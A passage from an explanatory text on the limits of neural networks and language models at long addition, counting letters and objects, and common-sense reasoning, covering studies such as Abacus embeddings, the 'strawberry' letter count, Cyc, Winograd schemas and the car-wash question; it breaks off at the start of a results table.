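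Unlike the cards, addition doesn't have to be worked through in sequence, even though the school procedure passes the carry along one column at a time. The carry into each column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to exactly 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and otherwise none does. In the worked sum, the nearest such column is the units column for all seven columns to its left, and its digits add up to 10, so all seven receive a carry. The network can work out every carry simultaneously, so a fixed number of layers is enough, up to the length at which its limited numerical precision prevents it from telling positions apart.

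*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, likewise places addition among the tasks that modern networks can represent exactly, but concludes that current language models have not learned a reliable way to add.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) demonstrates the gap directly. An AI agent wrote new neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) into two small language models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agent could practise only on sums of up to 12 digits. In all ten official attempts, the altered model correctly answered every sum in a hidden test, which had 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers grew.

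So a small language model can add exactly with a modest extension, but a standard training method doesn't achieve this. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the agent could use knowledge of how addition works to design a circuit, while fine-tuning relied only on examples. The comparison also tested only one fine-tuning method, and other kinds of training have done much better on long sums.

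### From short sums to long ones

Length generalisation means solving problems longer than any seen in training. It is the most natural test of whether a network has learned column addition, since a person who can add five-digit numbers needs only patience to add fifty-digit numbers.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) found that standard transformers had trouble with long sums even after several million examples, and that they had more difficulty telling which column each digit belongs in than carrying. A transformer usually receives each token's position in the whole text, so to match the hundreds digits of two numbers, it has to work out how far each digit is from the end of its own number.

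The study's solution, Abacus embeddings, labels every digit with its place in its own number, so digits in the same column carry the same label. During training, the labels start from a random value instead of always from one, so the network is trained on high labels even though it never sees a long number. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the best networks reached about 99% accuracy on sums of 100 digits. In earlier work, networks needed training sums of up to 40 digits to do well at 100. Even then, networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% accuracy at 90.

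This method builds in a good deal of human knowledge. A person chose to line up digits by place, and ordinary code supplies the labels, so the labels are an input feature much like KataGo's liberty marks. The network still has to learn the digit sums and the carrying. The range of the random starting value, normally 100, also roughly limits how long the numbers can be, because the network never trains on labels beyond it.

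Researchers can help a network learn addition without changing the network itself by writing the numbers backwards. If the answer begins with the units, each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal that this works because transformers tend to extend a method to longer inputs when it can be written as a short program using only operations that suit a transformer. Backward addition has such a program, while ordinary addition needs a longer one. Here too, a person has solved part of the problem by choosing the order in which to work.

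Training a network on written intermediate steps gives it even more help, because the examples spell out the procedure column by column, but the network still has to execute that procedure without errors.

*Self-Improving Transformers* uses a method that requires far less knowledge of addition. A standard transformer first trains on short sums. It then answers slightly longer ones, a filter discards answers that look unreliable, and the model trains on the rest. Repeating this with longer and longer sums took the model from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. An earlier self-training method had gone from 6 digits to 24 on ordinary addition, written from left to right.

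People contribute only the idea of gradually increasing the length and a way to filter answers, and both would work for other tasks. This result is the best evidence in this group that better training can close the gap. The filter is the weak point, because any mistake it misses becomes training data for the next round. A systematic error on long runs of carries might survive for many rounds, since random sums would rarely reveal it.

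### Language models on long sums in 2026

Bie and colleagues asked widely used models from 2025 and earlier to add pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long, with 100 sums at each length. The prompt asked for only the answer. Larger models generally did better, but accuracy still fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except one that could run code. Most were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

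Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds as though one number had been shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might answer 5,679,006, which is the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column's total is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10. Together these accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

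Misalignment seems to depend on how digits are grouped in the model's input. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, with any remaining one or two at the end, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1, which apparently groups digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini models receive single digits and mostly shifted numbers by one place. Abacus embeddings were designed to solve the same problem in models thousands of times smaller.

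The close carry errors suggest that the models judge a carry by rough size. A column total of 15 obviously produces a carry and a total of 4 obviously doesn't, while 9 and 10 are nearly the same size. A network that estimates, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would be expected to go wrong there. (That is a conjecture, since nobody has traced long sums inside the models that Bie and colleagues tested.)

These errors also occurred largely independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability

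$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. With a hypothetical $p$ of 1%, a model would avoid carrying errors on 82% of random 100-digit sums, but on only 37% of 100-digit sums like the one worked above, where every column is a close carry. Accuracy on random sums can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on sums chosen to be difficult.

Some models may also know the school procedure without consistently using it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as problems get longer. On ordinary addition, the formula fitted a Gemini Flash model and DeepSeek but not Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. It fitted all three when the prompt made them split the numbers into digits and write out every step. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may have been choosing different methods for problems of different lengths.

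Newer models do much better when they have room to reason. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, in most cases allowing up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The description of the test mentions no calculator or code. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for some of the models.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
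|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models also got every multiplication right, up to 20 digits by 20. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of its 40 longest sums wrong, and those 40 sums contain 26,000 columns in total. Few people with a pencil would do as well. The claim that language models can't add long numbers was fair for the 2025 models when they answered directly, but it is out of date for the best models when they can write out their work.

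The two studies don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from the extra reasoning. Reasoning alone is not enough. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of the 220 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one, because it ran out of tokens on the other 217. Many of the larger models' failures also came from running out of tokens. In a thousand-digit sum, the limit allows about 33 tokens per column, which is not much if the model restates or checks its work. Some of the zeros in the table might improve with a higher limit.

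In their remaining errors, however, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit. Their answers looked like all the others but differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

With 20 sums at each length and one attempt at each, small differences between models mean little. Even a model with a true error rate above 10% could get all 20 right. Like Bie and colleagues, Mohsenvand used randomly generated numbers, and the longest run of nines in a random thousand-digit sum is typically about three columns. The shortcut at the start of this section would handle many such runs correctly in shorter sums. A better test for a missing procedure would compare random sums with sums of the same length in which one carry travels the whole way, but neither study did this.

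### A network that adds one column at a time

Mohsenvand's own system, also called Sketchpad, answered all 220 problems correctly using the same tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B. A program lays out the numbers on a grid and shows the network one column at a time, with the carry and the two digits. The network gives the column's total, and the program writes it down and moves one column to the left. The network keeps no record of the previous steps.

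The network can therefore receive only 242 different columns, each with a carry or none and a digit or a blank in each of the two other cells. Mohsenvand checked all 242, then repeated the check on the laptop that runs the system, because rounding differences between machines can change an answer. If all 242 answers are right and the surrounding program is correct, every sum of any length is guaranteed to be right, including those with the longest carries, whereas testing random sums could not give that guarantee.

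Training taught the network these answers. Before training, it got only 12 right out of the 2,446 views that Sketchpad uses for all its operations. For addition, however, what it learned is equivalent to a 242-entry lookup table of single-digit sums. The hand-written program lines up the columns, takes them in order and puts the carry in the network's next view. Those are the steps that language models get wrong on their own. By the standard used for KataGo's tools, most of Sketchpad's reasoning about long sums is hand-coded.

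Mohsenvand also proves that the guarantee depends on hiding the earlier steps. When a network can read what it has already written, as in a chain of thought, then for any finite set of tests, some network passes them all but fails on a longer problem. The proof constructs one that looks up each step correctly but has a slight bias towards the wrong answer, which grows with the number of steps and is too weak to change the result at any length tested. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol has such a flaw, but its results at a thousand digits can't guarantee its results at ten thousand.

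## Counting letters and objects

Counting is simpler than column addition because it only requires adding one for each item. Yet *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most language models answered 2, instead of 3, when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". It calls the question a classic way to trick a model.

### What the model receives

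OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the word into three tokens, according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*

| Token | Letters | Number of r's |
|---|---|---|
| st | s, t | 0 |
| raw | r, a, w | 1 |
| berry | b, e, r, r, y | 2 |

The model receives an identifying number for each token. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token has five letters or that two of them are r's, so the model has to learn this from texts that happen to reveal the spelling. To answer the question, it must recover the spelling and then count the r's. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

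*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* attributes the mistake to the tokens alone, but the workaround it describes suggests otherwise. If a user asks ChatGPT to list the letters in order and then asks how many r's are in the list, it answers 3. The model must have been able to spell the word, and it could count the r's once it had written the letters out. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, answered the original question correctly without this help, after about 22 seconds.

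Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count how often each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words. The prompt included a worked example, "strawberry", with the correct counts. GPT-4o did best, but got at least one letter wrong in 17% of the words. Most of the models did so in more than half.

Rare words were no harder than common ones. Letter repetition mattered most. The models were usually right about letters that occur once and seldom reported letters that aren't in the word, but they did much worse on letters that occur twice, where most of their errors were undercounts. It made little difference whether both copies were in one token or in two. The researchers conclude that the models can detect letters but have trouble counting them.

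This is evidence against one explanation of the answer 2, that the model has learned which letters each token contains but not how many of each, and so counts one r in "raw" and one in "berry". Such a model would correctly count two copies in different tokens. Tokenisation may still contribute to the errors, because the models had to infer the spelling in both cases. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) attribute more of the errors to tokenisation. They also argue that a model could in principle count perfectly by writing out its steps, which is consistent with the success of listing the letters first.

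### Why counting is awkward for a transformer

A transformer can have trouble counting even when every item is a separate token. Its attention heads gather information from other tokens by taking weighted averages, and an average gives a proportion, not a total. Two r's among ten letters and four among twenty produce the same average, so the network must also use the length to compute the count.

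Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, analysed two ways a transformer could count. One is to build a histogram. If there are three kinds of token, a, b and c, the network can represent them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average over the sequence a, a, b, a is then (0.75, 0.25, 0), and multiplying by the length gives three a's and one b. This works only if the network represents each token with at least as many numbers as there are kinds of token. With fewer, the representations overlap, so each b also counts as a small fraction of an a, and the errors can add up over a long sequence.

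The other way to count is for an attention head to attend only to the tokens being counted. Attention weights add up to 1, so each of $c$ matching tokens receives a weight of $1/c$, and the network has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. Telling 2 from 3 is easy because 1/2 and 1/3 differ by about 0.17, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does this conversion has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length.

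Neither limit explains why models miscount the letters in "strawberry", because the alphabet has only 26 letters and, as Fu and colleagues note, many current models are already larger than the theory requires. The limits matter more for long lists with many different items. Even there, *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can in principle compute much more complicated properties of counts, such as whether one polynomial of the counts is greater than another. As with addition, though, training may not find weights that do this.

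Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count the tokens in a sequence. Errors grew with the number of kinds of token until the networks did no better than guessing the average. Extra layers delayed this but didn't prevent it. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens made far larger errors on longer ones.

The researchers also tested four general language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, asking each for the count straight away. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training had included much more code, mathematics or artificial logic problems, did far better, though their errors also rose. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the transformer design and recommend external tools. But they did not test large models, and the large differences between models of similar size suggest that training matters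 greatly. Small models can also fail when they write out the steps, as Gemma 2 did when it lost its place and inserted items that were not in the list.

### Counting past the numbers seen in training

Children learn the first few number words one at a time, then realise that each further word means one more item. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, asked whether networks generalise in the same way. They trained networks to keep a running count of up to 50 items, then tested them on counts of 51 to 100.

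A network that never produced the number 73 in training is unlikely to produce it in a test. Chang and Bisk therefore started each count from a given number, so a count that starts at 20 reaches 61 after 41 items. This let the networks practise numbers up to 100 without ever seeing more than 50 items.

All the transformers counted perfectly within the training range. Beyond it, the four-layer models were 46% to 99% accurate, depending on how they represented position. Even the best one failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Chang and Bisk report the best of five training runs, so these figures overstate typical accuracy.

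Older recurrent networks needed only one layer to count correctly past 50. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and applies the same learned step to each, so a step that works for the sixth item also works for the sixtieth. A transformer can't repeat one learned step like this in a single pass. Wu gave a similar reason for KataGo's trouble with liberties. Newer recurrent networks, which their designers had simplified to speed up training, generalised less well than the older ones.

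Transformers did much better when they were also trained to count a second kind of item up to 100. Two of the five four-layer transformers then counted the first kind perfectly up to 100 as well. Training on larger counts of one kind of item can therefore extend a transformer's range for another, but this differs from the leap that children make when learning to count.

### How a language model keeps track of line length

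Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict when a line will end, which depends on the number of characters, but the model receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. Lindsey and colleagues had already traced how the same Anthropic model adds 36 and 59.

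One example from Gurnee and colleagues is the Gettysburg Address with at most 40 characters per line. The third line begins "a new nation, conceived in Liberty,", which is 35 characters. Adding a space and "and" makes 39, which fits, but adding "dedicated" would make 49, so the model should start a new line. They tried widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

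Claude has learned how many characters each token contains. It adds up the token lengths since the last line break to find its position in the line, and uses the earlier lines to estimate the maximum width. It compares the two to find how much room is left, then checks whether the predicted next word will fit.

The model represents its position with ten features that cover overlapping ranges of character counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so their relative strengths indicate a position more precisely than either does alone. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Together, the features trace a twisting curve through a six-dimensional part of the network's internal activity, with each character count at a point on the curve.

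The model represents the maximum line width along a similar curve. To compare the two, an attention head in effect rotates one curve so it lines up with the other at a certain offset. The head responds strongly when the position is a particular distance from the end of the line. Several heads respond to different distances, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

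Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing that part of the model's activity had a large effect on its predictions only where a line break came next. They also replaced the internal count for a 42-character line with the typical activity for other lengths, which changed whether the model broke the line.

Tokens don't prevent a model from learning about the characters inside them. Every line break in the training text gives it practice at estimating token lengths, but questions about the letters in a word are presumably much rarer. Practice may matter more than model size. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

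Still, Claude's learned method is closer to estimating than to counting one by one. A simple classifier that the researchers trained to read the count from an early layer was typically off by about five characters. They tested only lines of up to 150 characters, so the method might not extend to much longer ones. They also found character sequences that disrupted the count by diverting particular attention heads, which they compare to visual illusions.

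### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

A vision language model combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. In early tests, these models had trouble with very simple pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2024 study *Vision language models are blind* reported an accuracy of 58.07% and found that models counted better when the objects were further apart.

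That result suggested poor visual perception, but Vo and colleagues suspected that what a model had learned about a familiar object could also interfere with counting. They changed one countable detail in pictures of familiar things, for example giving a puma five legs or an Adidas shoe four stripes. They also added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, added or removed a line on a Go board, and removed or replaced one piece on a chessboard. People checked the pictures and rejected any that were unclear.

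The researchers tested five leading models from early 2025 with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average results on the altered set, which also includes optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. An "expected" answer would be right for the familiar version or, in a grid, would fit the surrounding pattern.

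| Pictures | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The illusions raise the average, because those questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing would get half of them right. Without the illusions, the average would be about 11%. People did much better on the altered animals, counting the legs correctly 94% of the time after seeing a picture for two seconds and 50% of the time after a fifth of a second.

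A model can recognise a puma and answer 4 without counting its legs, so the perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that it can count.

Vo and colleagues tried several ways to help:

| Change | Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to double-check | all five | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tell it to rely only on what is visible | all five | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Enlarge the picture from 384 to 1,152 pixels | all five | 15.4% | 18.3% |
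| Provide tools for cropping and zooming | o4-mini | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Remove the background | all five | 17.1% | 38.1% |

The tools helped so little partly because o4-mini used them on only about 30% of the questions. It got 52% of those right, but it may have chosen to use the tools on easier questions. Even when it used the tools, it scored only 8% on the animals.

Examples and hints helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61% when it was given a labeled example of a five-legged animal and a warning that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same help, o4-mini improved from almost zero to only 8%, and its reasoning sometimes contradicted the labels. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that directing two open models to a specific part of the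 picture can also remove the bias.

Longer reasoning seems to have helped most with chess pieces. Models without it scored below 10%, o3 and o4-mini scored over 40%, and the newer GPT-5 reached 85%. But GPT-5 got only 5% of the animals right and averaged 31% overall, while Grok-4 averaged 18%. Both models came out in mid-2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### Perception, expectation or counting

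To find out whether the image encoder had missed the extra leg, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the encoder's output, and it was right 95% of the time. The complete model did no better than chance and answered 4 for 99% of the five-legged animals. So the encoder's output apparently contained the information needed to tell the animals apart, but the language model didn't use it.

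This is good evidence that expectation overrides perception in that model, though larger models may work differently. The classifier may also have had an easier task than counting, because an image generator had added the fifth leg and might have left other traces in the picture.

However, expectation can't be the whole explanation. Removing the background, which helped suggest the usual answer, cut the share of expected but wrong answers from 76% to 35%, but accuracy rose only to 38%. The share of answers that were wrong in some other way rose from about 7% to about 27%.

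A test with plain rectangles supports the same conclusion. Using the last layer of the language model, a classifier could perfectly distinguish pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five, yet the complete model was right only 66% of the time. The model had little reason to expect either answer, so the failure probably lay in turning the information in that layer into a number.

Expectation may also contribute to mistakes with letters. Most letters occur in a word once or not at all, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favour the answers 0 and 1 because they have seen them most often. That would explain why the models usually undercount repeated letters, but not why they sometimes answer 2 for a letter that occurs once.

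Models trained to point at objects did better on the altered pictures. Moondream-2B, which is tiny by current standards, averaged 33%, more than any of the five leading models. On most of the tasks it only listed coordinates, and ordinary code counted the entries, a step that takes one line. The code can't miscount, so any mistake must come from the network missing an object, marking it twice or marking the wrong thing. Moondream was right on 74% of the animal pictures, but only 2% of the game boards and none of the patterned grids.

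## Everyday common sense: written by hand in Cyc, learned by language models

Adding two numbers or counting a list takes at most a few lines of code, but nobody has found a short procedure for common sense, which includes everyday knowledge such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write this knowledge down by hand, one statement at a time. His project, Cyc, is probably the most ambitious attempt yet at hand-coded reasoning.

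### What an assertion looks like

To find out what needed writing, Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader to know something. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that somebody leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". The wet head must be the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. If the sentence said "roof" instead of "head", "its" would refer to the barn. (Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models.)

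A member of staff would then generalise the fact as far as it stayed true, in this case to "animals have heads". She would also record that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. Each statement went into Cyc as a logical formula. "People love their children" becomes

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big((\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \land \text{parent}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big),$$

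where $\forall$ stands for "for every", $\land$ for "and", and $\Rightarrow$ for "implies".

Almost all of Cyc's statements are true only by default. When they conflict, Cyc collects the arguments on each side and generally uses the more specific one. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque at home. Statements also belong to contexts, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and still answer that there are none in the real world.

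### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Lenat and Marcus give six rules that are enough to work out whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. The table shows how the rules fit together.

| Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A person's daughter is one of their children. | The girl is the watcher's child. |
| People love their children. | The watcher loves her. |
| Anyone who sees an event knows who did what. | The watcher knows that she walked. |
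| Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment. | She has accomplished something significant. |
| Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy. | The watcher is happy. |
| People smile when something makes them happy. | The watcher is smiling. |

The program proves its answer by contradiction. It assumes that the watcher is not smiling, combines statements two at a time, and stops when it has derived both a statement and its opposite. The chain of steps serves as an explanation of the answer.

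The logic is exact, but the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. If each of the six rules independently held 95% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 74% of the time. A long chain of common-sense rules is therefore much less dependable than a long column addition, where every step is certain.

The search for such chains is also slow, because the program has to find the few useful statements among tens of millions. Cyc's programmers wrote specialised reasoners to speed it up. One reasoner stores in advance which places lie inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

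Cyc also had a general reasoner that could in principle handle any problem, and used it as a last resort. Lenat's team noticed that this reasoner had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and in about 2013 they turned it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. When Cyc proved too slow for a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another specialised reasoner. Cyc's speed in a new field therefore depended on more programming by hand.

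### What Cyc cost and what came of it

By 2002 the project had used about $60 million and 600 person-years of work, and by 2023 the total had reached 2,000 person-years. Hiring more people didn't help, because larger teams generally got less done in total. But a well-chosen general rule could save a lot of work. It would take around a hundred million separate rules to tell Cyc that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is not any of the others (that a moose is not a mouse, for example). The staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

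Companies and agencies used Cyc for particular jobs. The search engine Lycos used it to interpret ambiguous search terms until 2001, and researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to turn medical questions in English into database queries. In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for chains of biological causes that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. Some chains implied further effects, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, that could be checked against patient records.

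None of this made Cyc generally capable. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it a catastrophic failure because it needed endless amounts of data and could not develop on its own. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too shallow or narrow, its English too weak and its reasoning too slow. The weak English is especially serious because Cyc can't reason about a question until it has been translated into logic. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company, possibly because it is a closed system. Being closed also makes claims about its abilities hard to check, and most of the figures above come from Lenat himself.

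Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc by arguing that most rival systems became fast by giving up the ability to express things people routinely say, such as what one person hopes another believes. Cyc kept that ability, and it can show the source of every step in an answer. They also argue that common sense is hard to learn from text alone because people seldom write down what everybody knows; few texts, for example, mention whether people believe that cats can breathe.

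If that last argument is right, a program that has learned only from text should do badly on questions that depend on unstated knowledge. Another group of researchers had already designed a test with such questions.

### Winograd schemas

The sentence about the horse and the barn resembles a Winograd schema, a type of test question that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 thesis. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

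A reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit inside a container if the thing is too big or the container too small. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the first noun, gives the right answer for one sentence and the wrong answer for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

Levesque also ruled out two kinds of giveaway. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about whether a racing car or a school bus was going "so fast" is too easy because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

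These conditions make schemas hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) estimates that people get around 95% right.

The only formal competition took place in 2016. It used 60 pronoun problems from published texts, which the organisers meant to be about as hard as Winograd schemas but which had no paired sentence with a changed word. The winner, a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the other entrants used hand-written knowledge, but they had included only what the published examples required, and on new examples they did no better than chance. (Cyc's approach was to write down general knowledge without regard to a particular test, so this is weak evidence against it.)

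Learned systems then improved quickly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first result better than chance on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. By May 2019 Vid Kocijan had reached 72.5% with a language model, and in November another team reached 90.1%.

### Cues, leaked answers and harder tests

The test's creators did not conclude that the problem of common sense was solved. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence, and Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, say Hofstadter was right.

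Some sentences could be solved by word association alone. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 that most studies use. These can't explain the success by themselves, because even if the system that scored 90.1% got all 37 right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right.

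Scoring sentences one at a time may have inflated the systems' results more. A system that is right about 90% of the sentences could still get one sentence wrong in a fifth of the pairs, and so fail to show in those pairs that it responds to the word that changes. Davis had also published the sentences on the web, so they could have been included in language models' training text. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and others in which existing models scored significantly lower after corrections for lenient scoring, leftover cues and leaked knowledge. That study examined models with extra training for the task, so it doesn't show how much the same problems raised later models' scores.

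The team behind the 90.1% result built WinoGrande to be a harder test. Paid online workers wrote its sentences, about 44,000 in all, and a program filtered out those with obvious statistical cues. But Kocijan and colleagues report that its schemas are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's conditions. In HellaSwag, another test from 2019, the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, with wrong answers chosen to fool the models of the time. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had roughly matched people on HellaSwag but was several points behind them on WinoGrande.

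Language models had evidently learned much that people rarely spell out, which counts against the strongest version of Lenat and Marcus's argument about text. It was less clear whether the models could use that knowledge on questions unlike those in familiar tests.

### Easy questions with something changed

Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, but a program that repeats the number of sisters given in the question might answer two. Nezhurina and colleagues' *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that the best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, broke down dramatically on questions of this kind. The models could handle control problems with a similar form, so misreading the words or numbers does not explain the failures.

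In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which tests whether models can still solve known school mathematics problems when the names and numbers are changed. One variant also adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Accuracy fell in all the models tested, drastically in some.

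SimpleBench contains everyday questions chosen because people find them easy and language models don't. It reports an average of 83.7% for people and 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the highest score it gives among the first 13 models. Scores then rose rapidly, and by late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-5 Pro. The human average comes from only nine people, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller than the measured gap of about seven points.

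### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a new question spread on social media. Someone who wants to wash their car says the nearest car wash is 50 metres from home, and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that sells access to language models, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly in an earlier trial, but on the absurd grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

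Correct answers can therefore hide bad reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to detect this in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). A model that has learned to treat driving as the safe answer would pass the car wash test without considering where the car needs to be. But it would still say "drive" if the trip were to buy a gift card, when walking is better.

They first varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Driving is the right choice at every distance, because the car is needed at the destination. But the preference for walking fell gradually with distance, along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere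 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. It had been right only once in Wunderlich's ten trials, so its answer also seems to depend on how the question is asked.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. The other version changes a word or so to remove that requirement. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp changes whether someone can carry the object. The researchers finalized all the questions before showing any to a model, so no model could have seen them in training. The table shows how often the people who checked the questions and a selection of the models chose the option that the requirement calls for.

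| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
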